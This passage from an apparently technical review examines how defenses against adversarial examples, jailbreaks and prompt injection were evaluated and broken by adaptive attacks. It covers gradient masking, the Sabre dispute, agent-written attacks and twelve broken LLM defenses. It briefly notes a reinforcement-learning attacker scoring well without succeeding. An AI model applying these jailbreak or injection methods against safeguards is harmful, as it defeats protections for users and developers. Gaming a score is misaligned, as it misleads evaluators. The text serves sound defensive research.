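| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where slope-following attacks find none | The sampled pictures | All pictures within the budget |
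| A larger budget doesn't increase success | Pictures within the smaller budget | Pictures within the larger budget |
| An attack with no budget limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | Pictures of other objects | All pictures |

An attacker allowed many steps can stop after one, and an attacker who has the weights can ignore them, so each has every option the weaker attacker has. A larger budget likewise includes every change a smaller one allows, but this shows only that success can't fall as the budget grows. Success must eventually rise because it has to reach 100% when there is no limit. The attacker can then replace a cat with a photograph of a truck, which even a perfect classifier would label differently.

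Some of the defense papers already contained these signs. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% under a black-box attack, which used adversarial examples built on a different network. By its own results, then, robust accuracy was 67% or less. The Defense-GAN paper reported that an attack with no limit on the size of the change fooled its strongest model less than 5% of the time.

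Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the five checks don't catch everything. A classifier can pass all of them and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

### The final attack as test data

For that reason, they want every evaluation to include an adaptive attack, with the final attack serving as test data. If developers keep changing a model after seeing its test score, they start to select models that happen to do well on the test examples, and the score rises faster than accuracy on new data.

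An attack can lose its value as a test in the same way. Suppose each redesign of a defense has a 5% chance of making one particular attack fail by accident, for instance by distorting the gradient it follows, without making the classifier more robust. After 20 independent redesigns, the chance that at least one has beaten the attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the designer publishes that version, its success against this attack is no evidence that it can withstand others.

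Rerunning the old attack on a redesigned defense can confirm that the designers fixed the known flaw, but only a new attack tests the general claim of robustness. Designers sometimes change the threat model too, as they did with Sabre, a defense published in 2024. The claim then needs a new test.

### Thirteen more defenses in 2020

Designers largely accepted the advice about adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defenses were tested with them in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences, attacked each under its own threat model, and broke them all. They had picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the field. The designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

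Seven of the defenses have directly comparable accuracy figures on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8 brightness steps, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was about 2.5.

| Defense | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under the new attack | What the original tests lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1% | 0% | A slope averaged over a wider area |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | A slope averaged over a wider area |
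| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | A numerically stable loss |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | A loss that matched the defense |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Enough steps and repetitions |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Attacking the random mixing directly |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Averaging over random draws |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Averaging over random draws |
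| Adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% | A loss aimed at one wrong label at a time |

The attacks used only existing techniques, so Tramèr and colleagues blame how designers tested their defenses, not a lack of tools. They also say some of the underlying ideas may have merit. For example, when they attacked ME-Net's classifier without its preprocessing step, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although its designers had never trained it on adversarial examples.

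**k-Winners-Take-All.** An ordinary network layer passes on all its positive values. A k-Winners-Take-All layer passes on only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer kept a tenth of its values. Small changes to an input image alter which values are largest, so the network's output jumps. The designers intended these jumps to invalidate the slope that attacks follow.

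Tramèr and colleagues plotted the model's output along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the image, so the gradient at any point describes only the stretch containing that point. The defense's designers had run gradient-based attacks for 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr's team tried 400, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

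They then estimated the average slope around the picture from 20,000 randomly altered copies. Averaging cancels out the individual flat stretches and leaves the overall direction. After 100 steps with this estimate, accuracy fell to 0%, and to 0.16% for the version with adversarial training.

The **error-correcting codes** defense gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The system chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. Because each network learns a different task, the designers hoped that an attack on one would not fool the others.

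Their paper reported almost 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right on ten equally common classes. The designers noted that accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy should have fallen much further.

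They found the likely cause in the code. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and then through a logarithm, and the attack's loss took another logarithm. Rounding can destroy the slope in these steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, for instance, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so its computed slope is zero. When they removed the network's sigmoid and logarithm and used a more stable loss, accuracy dropped below 20%. When they then targeted each of the nine wrong labels from five random starting points, accuracy fell below 5%.

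### How an adaptive attack becomes a static one

ME-Net deletes random pixels from a picture and fills them in again before classifying it. Researchers had already broken similar defenses, so the ME-Net paper tested the defense with BPDA, replacing the whole preprocessing step with the identity on the backward pass, and reported that it held.

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA in 2018 for the defenses they were attacking, which made it adaptive against them. It was static against ME-Net, because it predated that defense and nobody had adjusted it to the random deletion of pixels. Each step of the attack followed the gradient for one random set of missing pixels, but the defense deleted a different set on its next run. Restarting the attack many times didn't solve this, because every restart had the same fault. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random sets at each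 step, ME-Net's accuracy under attack fell from 35% to 15%.

Whether an attack is adaptive therefore depends on the defense it targets, and a paper can't show that its attack is adaptive by naming a well-known algorithm. Tramèr and colleagues ask other researchers not to use their thirteen attacks as templates, because for any attack, someone can build a defense that isn't robust but still stops it.

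### Weak attacks and defenses that had adapted to them

The evidence that a defense had adapted to its tests is strongest where its designers trained it on the same attack they later used to evaluate it.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training is the clearest example. Its designers trained the network against a weak attack of their own, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported 80% accuracy under that attack. Under BPDA, a stronger attack, accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

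ME-Net also made adversarial training less effective. A network that combined the two kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. k-Winners-Take-All weakened adversarial training too, and its designers had aimed it at gradient-based attacks from the start. The LID detector learned from adversarial examples produced by particular attacks, and it missed examples of another kind.

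For most of the other defenses, the sources show only weak attacks in the original tests. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was tested with an attack that took a single step along the gradient for one random draw. PixelDefend's designers ruled out an attack on the whole system as too difficult. The diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree about the less likely labels, was tested with only ten steps of PGD. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps and to 7% with three attempts per picture. They needed a different attack only for the last few pictures.

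A defense that breaks when the same attack is run longer has probably not adapted deeply to that attack. But these papers don't record how many versions the designers tried and discarded, so some tuning by hand may have gone unreported.

### Whether software can write adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that no tool will ever evaluate defenses comprehensively. As evidence, they cited AutoAttack, which only partly succeeded against two defenses that they broke completely. It also couldn't run directly on many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples.

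*Adaptive AutoAttack*, the tool from *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, narrowed the gap between automated and handmade attacks. Against k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, AutoAttack left 5.4% accuracy, the newer tool 2.3%, and the handmade attack 0.16%. The newer tool's developers had removed the technique behind the handmade attack from its library to see whether it would find another way. Against a different defense, which rejects suspicious inputs, AutoAttack left 77.6% accuracy and the best attack by the defense's designers left 31.6%. The newer tool lowered this to 26.9% by chaining eight attacks.

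The tool's results depend heavily on computing time. With an attack budget of 4 brightness steps, k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training kept 63.6% accuracy under the tool's normal time limit but only 17.7% when the attack could run for 38 hours. The developers also conceded that automated methods in 2021 could not find truly new attacks.

AI agents can go beyond a library of techniques. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 real defenses and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. The agents had to write a program that altered 1,000 pictures within the usual budgets. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy by more than half.

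Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real ones, breaking 11 of the 51, and its record shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Real defenses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on a picture | 31 |
| Compute a slope through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out an attack with many steps | 11 |

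Much of the agents' trouble was with ordinary software work. They broke none of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Obfuscated gradients also stopped them. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agents never found the right remedy, although researchers had published several in 2018.

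The later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and the best combination of agents broke 37%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so agents at the end of 2026 can do at least this well. In March 2026, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly revise existing attack programs. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 earlier methods at making language models comply with forbidden requests or obey planted instructions. They attacked language models, not image classifiers, but this kind of invention seemed out of reach in 2021.

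The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated therefore no longer holds. An agent that reads a defense's code and writes a working attack on it has produced an adaptive attack, even if it succeeds on only a third of the defenses. It is still true that no tool can evaluate defenses comprehensively, because a failed attack never proves robustness, whether a person or a program designed it. Agents have an advantage over a fixed package because they can devise a new attack after the designers have finished the defense. Designers who run the same agent after every revision may lose that advantage, since they are tuning the defense to the attacks that this agent tends to find.

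### Model-inversion defenses in 2026

Privacy researchers have recently repeated the mistakes of 2018. In a model-inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct recognizable faces of people in a model's training data. The attacker has white-box access to a face classifier and uses a separate program to generate a face, adjusting it until the classifier identifies it as the target person. An independent classifier then tests whether the face resembles that person.

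Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that designers often test defenses with one standard attack at its published settings. Smith et al. changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, as any white-box attacker could. The figures below are the share of reconstructions that the independent classifier matched to the right person before and after these changes, on two collections of celebrity photographs.

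| Model | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| NegLS | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |

NegLS trains the classifier to be overconfident, which disrupts the gradient that the standard attack follows. Under a stronger attack, it lost most of its apparent protection on FaceScrub, which is again a failure inside its own threat model. But the stronger attack also did better against the undefended model, so part of the increase in leakage reflects the standard attack's general weakness. NegLS still leaked less than the undefended model, though its lead fell from 72 percentage points to 28. On CelebA, its leakage barely changed, and its lead grew from 12 points to 34.

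Smith and colleagues describe the defenses as overfit to the standard attack. Their results show that low leakage often depended on that attack's settings, but not that the designers tuned their defenses to it. The designers of NegLS had tried both a different loss and larger steps, but only separately.

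## Sabre, a defense whose threat model was narrowed after it was attacked

Nearly all the designers whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 accepted the result. But when an outside researcher broke Sabre, its designers replied that some kinds of attack had never been part of its threat model.

Diallo and Patras (2024) presented Sabre at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. Sabre filters the frequencies that make up an input, reconstructs the input, and passes the result to a neural network. They reported that Sabre cut the attack success rate from 29% to 11% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

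In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced this apparent robustness to errors in the code that ran the attacks. He published the first version of the paper on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference, and last revised it on 1 July.

### Warning signs in the published results

Carlini explained in his blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) that Sabre's paper contained two results that no correct evaluation could produce. One was its accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image solid gray and so limits any classifier to about 10%. The blog post puts Sabre's reported accuracy at over 60%. The attack paper gives 92.66%, a value that the language model GPT-4 read off a graph and Carlini checked.

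Sabre also did better under attack than without one. In one comparison, it correctly classified 83% of unaltered inputs but 94% of attacked ones. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an input alone. Diallo and Patras said this was because Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which improves its accuracy. Carlini answered that an "attack" that does nothing would then be stronger than the ones they had used. Even if Diallo and Patras are right about the noise, Sabre's robust accuracy in that test was at most 83%.

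### The breaks and the repairs

The first error was that the evaluation code applied BPDA to Sabre's filter, replacing the filter's gradient with a substitute. The filter already had a usable gradient, and the substitute guided the attack less well. When Carlini removed BPDA by editing one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras said their first code release had been incomplete, and they released a new version with a step that rounds pixel values, which their paper had not described. Rounding blocks the gradients the attack relies on, so this time the attack needed BPDA, but the new code didn't apply it to the rounding step. Carlini added it, again by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell below baseline levels.

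The designers then told him that the repair needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. For six weeks, they neither described it nor sent him the code, and an appeal to the conference's program chairs did not help. They sent the code in late May, after he had published his attack. This time he disabled one line during the attack, and robust accuracy was again 0%.

The rounding step was a substantial addition. In the code Carlini published, the number of decimal places kept after rounding depends on the budget ε. For the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, rounding keeps none, so every pixel becomes fully black or fully white. If an attacker brightens a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding makes it black again. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that start between about 0.2 and 0.8.

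For a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the code rounds pixel values to one decimal place. An attacker can then change a rounded value only if the pixel starts within 0.031 of a rounding boundary, as about 63% of pixels do if their values are evenly spread. Each rounded value that changes jumps by 0.1, more than three times the budget. Rounding erases many changes on MNIST but can enlarge them on CIFAR-10, so results on one dataset are weak evidence about the other.

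### The designers' reply

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reproduces the reply from Diallo and Patras. They said that their threat model excluded random noise and gradient-free attacks, which use a model's outputs but not its gradients, and that designing attacks specifically against Sabre was future work. According to Carlini, they also told him, though not in this reply, that they had meant Sabre to resist only the attacks considered in their paper.

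Parts of this position are reasonable. No paper can try every attack, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guide that outsiders should re-evaluate defenses even when the designers have followed all of its advice. They also conceded that a short conference paper may not have room for every detail of a defense.

But the same guide calls the adaptive evaluation the most important part of a defense paper. Designers who leave it for later know how their defense does against some existing attacks, but not yet whether it is robust.

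On the threat model, Carlini also replied that a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient, so a defense claimed to resist such an attacker must also resist gradient-free attacks. He added that the Sabre paper had never limited its claim to the attacks it tested.

Sabre would have failed even with the stated exclusions, because Carlini's first two attacks were gradient-based and used the designers' own attack code with one line corrected. Excluding gradient-free attacks and random noise mainly removes two checks that the 2019 guide recommends for detecting faulty attacks like the designers' original. To put Carlini's attacks out of scope, Diallo and Patras would have had to limit their claim to the exact attacks they ran, including the coding errors. The first break therefore refuted the published claim within its own scope, and the later ones showed that the repairs had not made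 the defense robust.

The dispute suggests three conditions for a legitimate scope claim. The claim should be published before the attack, it should describe an attacker rather than a list of attacks, and it should not exclude an attacker weaker than one it includes.

### Publishing the claim before the attack

If designers could redraw the threat after seeing which attack succeeded, no attack could ever refute their claim.

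Designers don't have to announce every exclusion, though. For example, Carlini and colleagues treat tampering with a network's stored weights as outside the scope of adversarial-example defenses in general. Designers can rely on such a convention if it existed before the attack. Sabre's designers had no convention that excluded gradient-free attacks, because the guide had included advice to try them since 2019.

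Designers may also narrow a claim after an attack breaks their defense, if they present the narrower claim as new. A defense that fails against changes of up to 8 brightness steps might still hold against changes of up to 2. The old claim remains false, and the new one needs tests that the designers did not use to choose the new limit.

AI-Guardian, a defense from the 2023 IEEE S&P conference, shows that a claim published in advance can still be false. It openly relied on two secrets. Its server covered part of each image with a secret pattern before classifying it, then unscrambled the labels with a secret key. Its threat model let the attacker study the underlying classifier, which was public, and query the defended one. AI-Guardian claimed that an attacker could get the secrets only by hacking the server.

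In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) extracted the secrets with ordinary queries. For MNIST, he needed one black image and 784 images that each had a single bright pixel. If brightening a pixel left the server's output unchanged, the secret pattern covered that pixel. He worked out the label key from the public classifier by finding which wrong label was easiest to produce for each digit. He then searched for the pattern that best explained the server's answers.

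With all three secrets, he could make the defended classifier give his chosen wrong label in 92% of attempts, which cut its robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The designers had stated their scope properly, and the attack used only the access they had granted. The defense failed because attackers could extract the secrets through queries.

### Describing an attacker

Unlike a threat model, a list of attacks restricts the attacker's method, and real attackers have no reason to follow the list.

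The k-Winners-Take-All defense is a useful test of this condition because its designers stated a narrow aim before any break. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to defend against "gradient-based adversarial attacks". They didn't expect to remove adversarial examples, and asked whether a network could make them "evasive rather than eliminated".

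Even so, it is a poor scope claim, partly because the boundary is hard to draw. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense by following an averaged gradient, which could count as a gradient-based attack or not, since it doesn't rely on the gradient at the picture itself. Xiao and colleagues had also argued that their network would defeat any attack that estimates the gradient, so the result contradicts their argument even on a narrow reading.

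Sabre's designers also tested it as if gradient-based attacks were always stronger than black-box ones. The only black-box attacks they tried used adversarial examples built on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally. Given enough time, an attacker who sees only the defended network's final labels can do as well as one who follows gradients. A claim limited to gradient-based attacks does not cover that attacker, who needs less access than the attacker in the designers' white-box tests.

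A paper can test a defense against a list of attacks if it presents the result as a measurement and not as a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues presented their MNIST score this way, and they also stated a limit on the changes they meant the network to resist. Readers could tell the measurement from the broader goal, and later attackers knew what limit to stay within.

A list can also be enough for a tool with a fixed job. If a program is only meant to recognize exact copies of known malicious files, its makers can list those files, but they can't then advertise it as protection against people who write new ones.

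### Comparing strong and weak attackers

Here, one attacker is stronger than another if it can do everything the other can. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and use any gradient-free attack within the budget, or add random noise of the permitted size.

If a claim allows a white-box attacker but excludes these methods, robust accuracy is only the worst result the attacker can achieve without using some of the available options. Carlini's remark about discarding the gradient is an example of this problem.

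The excluded attacks may also be closer to what real attackers do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry and couldn't identify any real-world attacker who computes gradients. Designers who want a realistic threat model therefore have more reason to drop gradient-based attacks than gradient-free ones.

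The condition doesn't apply when each attacker can do something the other can't. An attacker who repaints four pixels of an MNIST digit can change those pixels by more than an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.3, though the first may seem weaker. The designers of adversarial training could therefore legitimately exclude the four-pixel attacker.

Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. Their reasoning also seems to count against another exception a designer might make, which is to exclude gradient-free attacks as too slow to be practical even for someone who has the weights. These attacks can need more than 100,000 queries on images.

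A limit on queries can be legitimate, however, when the attacker must query the model through the defender's server, because the defender can count the queries and cut the attacker off. Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian took 785 queries for an MNIST model, so a limit of 500 set in advance would have put that attack out of scope. The designers would still have had to enforce the limit against someone with several accounts. A query limit makes no sense in a white-box threat model, because the attacker can query a private copy without the defender knowing.

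### Why a revised defense needs a new evaluation

A robust accuracy score applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If designers add a rounding step, the system can give different answers to the same inputs, and attackers have to change their method.

If Diallo and Patras included rounding when they measured Sabre's published 11% attack success rate, their paper left out part of the system they tested. If they didn't, the figure doesn't apply to the repaired version. They told Carlini that they had omitted the details for lack of space and because the details weren't fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that either the defense didn't need the new component, in which case it was already broken without it, or it did, and the paper should have described it.

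Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the code and the trained model behind the published results, because the code is the most complete description of a defense. Releasing them would have let anyone check which version of Sabre the figures described. It would also have prevented the six weeks when the designers said they had a fix that nobody outside their team could test.

A repair can also make an attack fail without making the defense more robust. Sabre's rounding step removed the gradient that Carlini's first attack had followed, so that attack's failure against the second version was no evidence of robustness. Anyone evaluating the repaired defense has to start by working out how each added component affects the attack.

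Designers should do this work before they claim that the repair succeeded. Otherwise, people will trust each revision because of the original score until an outsider finds time to break it. Carlini compared Sabre to a hydra because each time he broke it, he had another component to evaluate. By the time the designers sent their code in late May, the change was about 300 lines long, and their published paper documented none of it.

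## Language-model defenses tested only against known prompts

Carlini and Sabre's designers argued about which attacks counted, but they agreed that an attack had to produce a wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than a set limit. Attacks on language models have no such limit, and the designers of defenses often have no agreed test of whether an attack succeeded.

The defenses address two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model processes for the user, hoping the model will follow them.

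### What changes when the input is text

Image researchers limit how much an attack can change a picture because a large change could change the correct label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks. If a model should never explain how to build a bomb, the wording of the request doesn't matter, so any text can be a legitimate attack.

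Researchers also disagree about what counts as harmful output. Early studies searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack, even if it was harmless. Later studies use a second language model to judge the answers, but judges make mistakes and attackers can fool them too. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score without stopping the prompts whose answers the judge misclassifies.

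Attacks on text are also harder to find. PGD can change pixel values in small steps, but an attack on text has to replace whole words or fragments of words, and the gradient is a poor guide to which replacements will help. In 2025, Rando and colleagues observed that people writing attacks by hand still found stronger ones than software did. The failure of an automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

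A threat model is still possible. For prompt injection, it can specify which part of the input the attacker controls, and success is often easy to check, for example by whether the model sent an unauthorized email. For jailbreaks, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes counting only prompts that a simple statistical filter accepts as ordinary language, and comparing attacks that use the same amount of compute. Attacks adapted to the filter succeeded less often than their original versions did without it, so the filter constrains attackers.

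Most researchers don't set such a limit. When a defended model produces something harmful, its designers can then blame either the definition of harm or how it was enforced, and the failure alone doesn't show which was at fault.

### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) distinguishes defenses that define unsafe outputs badly from defenses that enforce their definition badly. Let D\* be the set of outputs that are actually unsafe, and D the set that a defense treats as unsafe. An attack that produces an output in D\* but outside D exposes a bad definition, while one that produces an output in D exposes bad enforcement. The paper makes the two sets identical by calling an output unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital.

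The experiment used three small open models and 3,552 ChatGPT-generated questions that invite the word "purple", such as what color red and blue make. Without a defense, the models avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of good and bad answers), all three avoided it every time.

The attackers had white-box access and used a search algorithm called GCG to find a string of characters that, when added to a question, makes the model begin its answer with "Purple". With these strings, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues then added four other defenses to the fine-tuned models, one at a time. The table shows the range, across the three models, of how often they avoided the word.

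| Added defense | Strings found before the defense was added | Attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ten of the strings | 100% | 0% to 8.7% |
| Paraphrasing each question first | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% to 37.5% |
| Showing the model examples of refusals | 0% to 100% | 0% to 6.7% |
| Rejecting improbable text | 100% | 0% to 24.2% |

The strings used to test adversarial training were different from the ten used in training, but they came from the same search on the same earlier model. A new search against the retrained model revealed a weakness that the held-out strings had missed, just as withheld images had missed the breakdown in FGSM training. The new search needed more steps, though. For one model, the search took 100 steps before any defense, 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after adversarial training.

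The only kind of defense that worked was an output filter, a program that withholds any finished answer containing "purple". It would allow an answer that spells the word backwards, which is correct under this definition.

An output filter for real harms can only work as well as its definition of harm. Kim and colleagues filtered model outputs with the same automatic scorer that a benchmark uses to measure toxic language. Measured toxicity on that benchmark fell from between 32% and 92%, depending on the model, to 0%. But the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions when they used it as a filter.

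Kim and colleagues built their own versions of these defenses for an artificial task, so their results don't refute any published claim. But they show that fine-tuning and input filters can fail even when nobody disputes what counts as a failure.

### Twelve published defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested defenses that others had published in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which they released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. They followed the original papers' evaluation procedures and added some benchmarks of their own.

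Each attack was a loop that proposed a text, scored the defended system's response, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. One version followed gradients, another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts. The researchers chose the version they expected to work best against each defense. They also ran a competition for human attackers. They checked the successful attacks by hand because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes scored well without succeeding.

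| Defense | Design | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimized against known jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
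| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text disrupts a task with a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

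Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Many used static attacks, such as lists of prompts that had worked on earlier models. Others ran a general-purpose search without adapting it to the defense.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show how little a static test can reveal. Nasr and colleagues ran both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. The benchmark comes with fixed attacks, whose success rate was as low as 1%. Adaptive attacks raised it above 95% for both defenses. The detailed results, with the fixed attack first and the adaptive one second, vary by model:

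| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, the fixed attack worked only 5% of the time on that model. On GPT-5 Mini the attack never worked, with or without a defense, so a score of 0% on that model does not measure the defense's effect.

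Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defenses add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger attack budget would break that model too. They ran the search only once per task and saw large differences between runs, so the gap might shrink with more attempts, but the published numbers don't rule out a real effect.

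The twelve defenses are also not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because injected text can't change that plan, so the attack would fail on most of their tasks. The result therefore doesn't extend to such defenses, though they suit fewer tasks.

### What three of the original papers had claimed

Whether these failures are in scope depends on each paper's threat model. Of the three defenses considered here, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest one. The attacker may know the developer's prompt and its format and may change the data in any way, but cannot alter the prompt. The attack by Nasr and colleagues changed only the data, so it was in scope.

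However, the new attack refuted less than its success rate suggests. Chen and colleagues had reported success rates of 2% or less for handwritten attacks but 56% to 58% for GCG, and had written that StruQ was not yet fully secure. Their results had already shown that robustness was at most 44%, and the new attack lowered that bound to about zero. The attack does contradict their looser statement that the design is "secure against most prompt injections", unless "most" refers only to the types of attack they had listed.

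Spotlighting is harder to judge. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls it a robust defense and reports that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. The paper tells readers to assume that the attacker has seen the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. But it gives no full threat model, and its 1,000 test documents all contained variations on one simple request to print a keyword.

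They described three versions and advised against the simplest, which only marks the start and end of the untrusted text, because an attacker who knew the markers could get around it. Nasr and colleagues say the version they tested uses special delimiters, which sounds like the simplest version. If so, the result confirms a weakness the designers had already pointed out and leaves their recommended versions untested. The original claim is too vague for this to be a clear in-scope failure.

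Hines and colleagues also tried showing the model a few examples of attacks. This cut the attack success rate below 5%, but they distrusted the result because the examples resembled their test attacks, which created a risk of overfitting. Their 1,000 variations on one request deserve similar suspicion.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later report on a related defense, is more specific about the defense's limits. It describes a version that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. The report found that the markers work mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger the model, and predicted that the defense would do poorly against attacks in some languages, which other researchers can test.

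MELON relies on a hidden step. Even if its designers had claimed only that it stops attackers who don't know about that step, the claim would have failed. Nasr and colleagues report that their attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defense.

### The objection about the attackers' resources

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how many resources it takes to break them. A designer could object that few real attackers have this much computing power or the help of more than 500 people, the number who entered the competition for $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can rely on attacks needing too many resources, as encryption does, but only if those resources are beyond current technology. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

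The rewriting attack also needed fairly few queries in the AgentDojo tests. Across the models and defenses, it typically took between 13 and 110 to find its first success, not counting the tasks where it found none in 800. People and software both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The participants together broke all 29, and the software broke 69%. The best single participant who tried all 29 broke 75%, so one person could also outperform the software.

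The objection is stronger if a defense claims only to make attacks harder. In the competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, though it made no such difference on GPT-5. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. A designer who wants credit for making attacks harder can include a query budget in the threat model.

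### Benchmarks that state their scope

Some benchmarks published in 2026 do set such a budget. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a study from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), language models attacked one another in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or reviewing a paper. The attacker could try up to 15 times and learn from each response, while the defender began each round with no memory of the last. The models responded only in text, without using tools or taking real actions.

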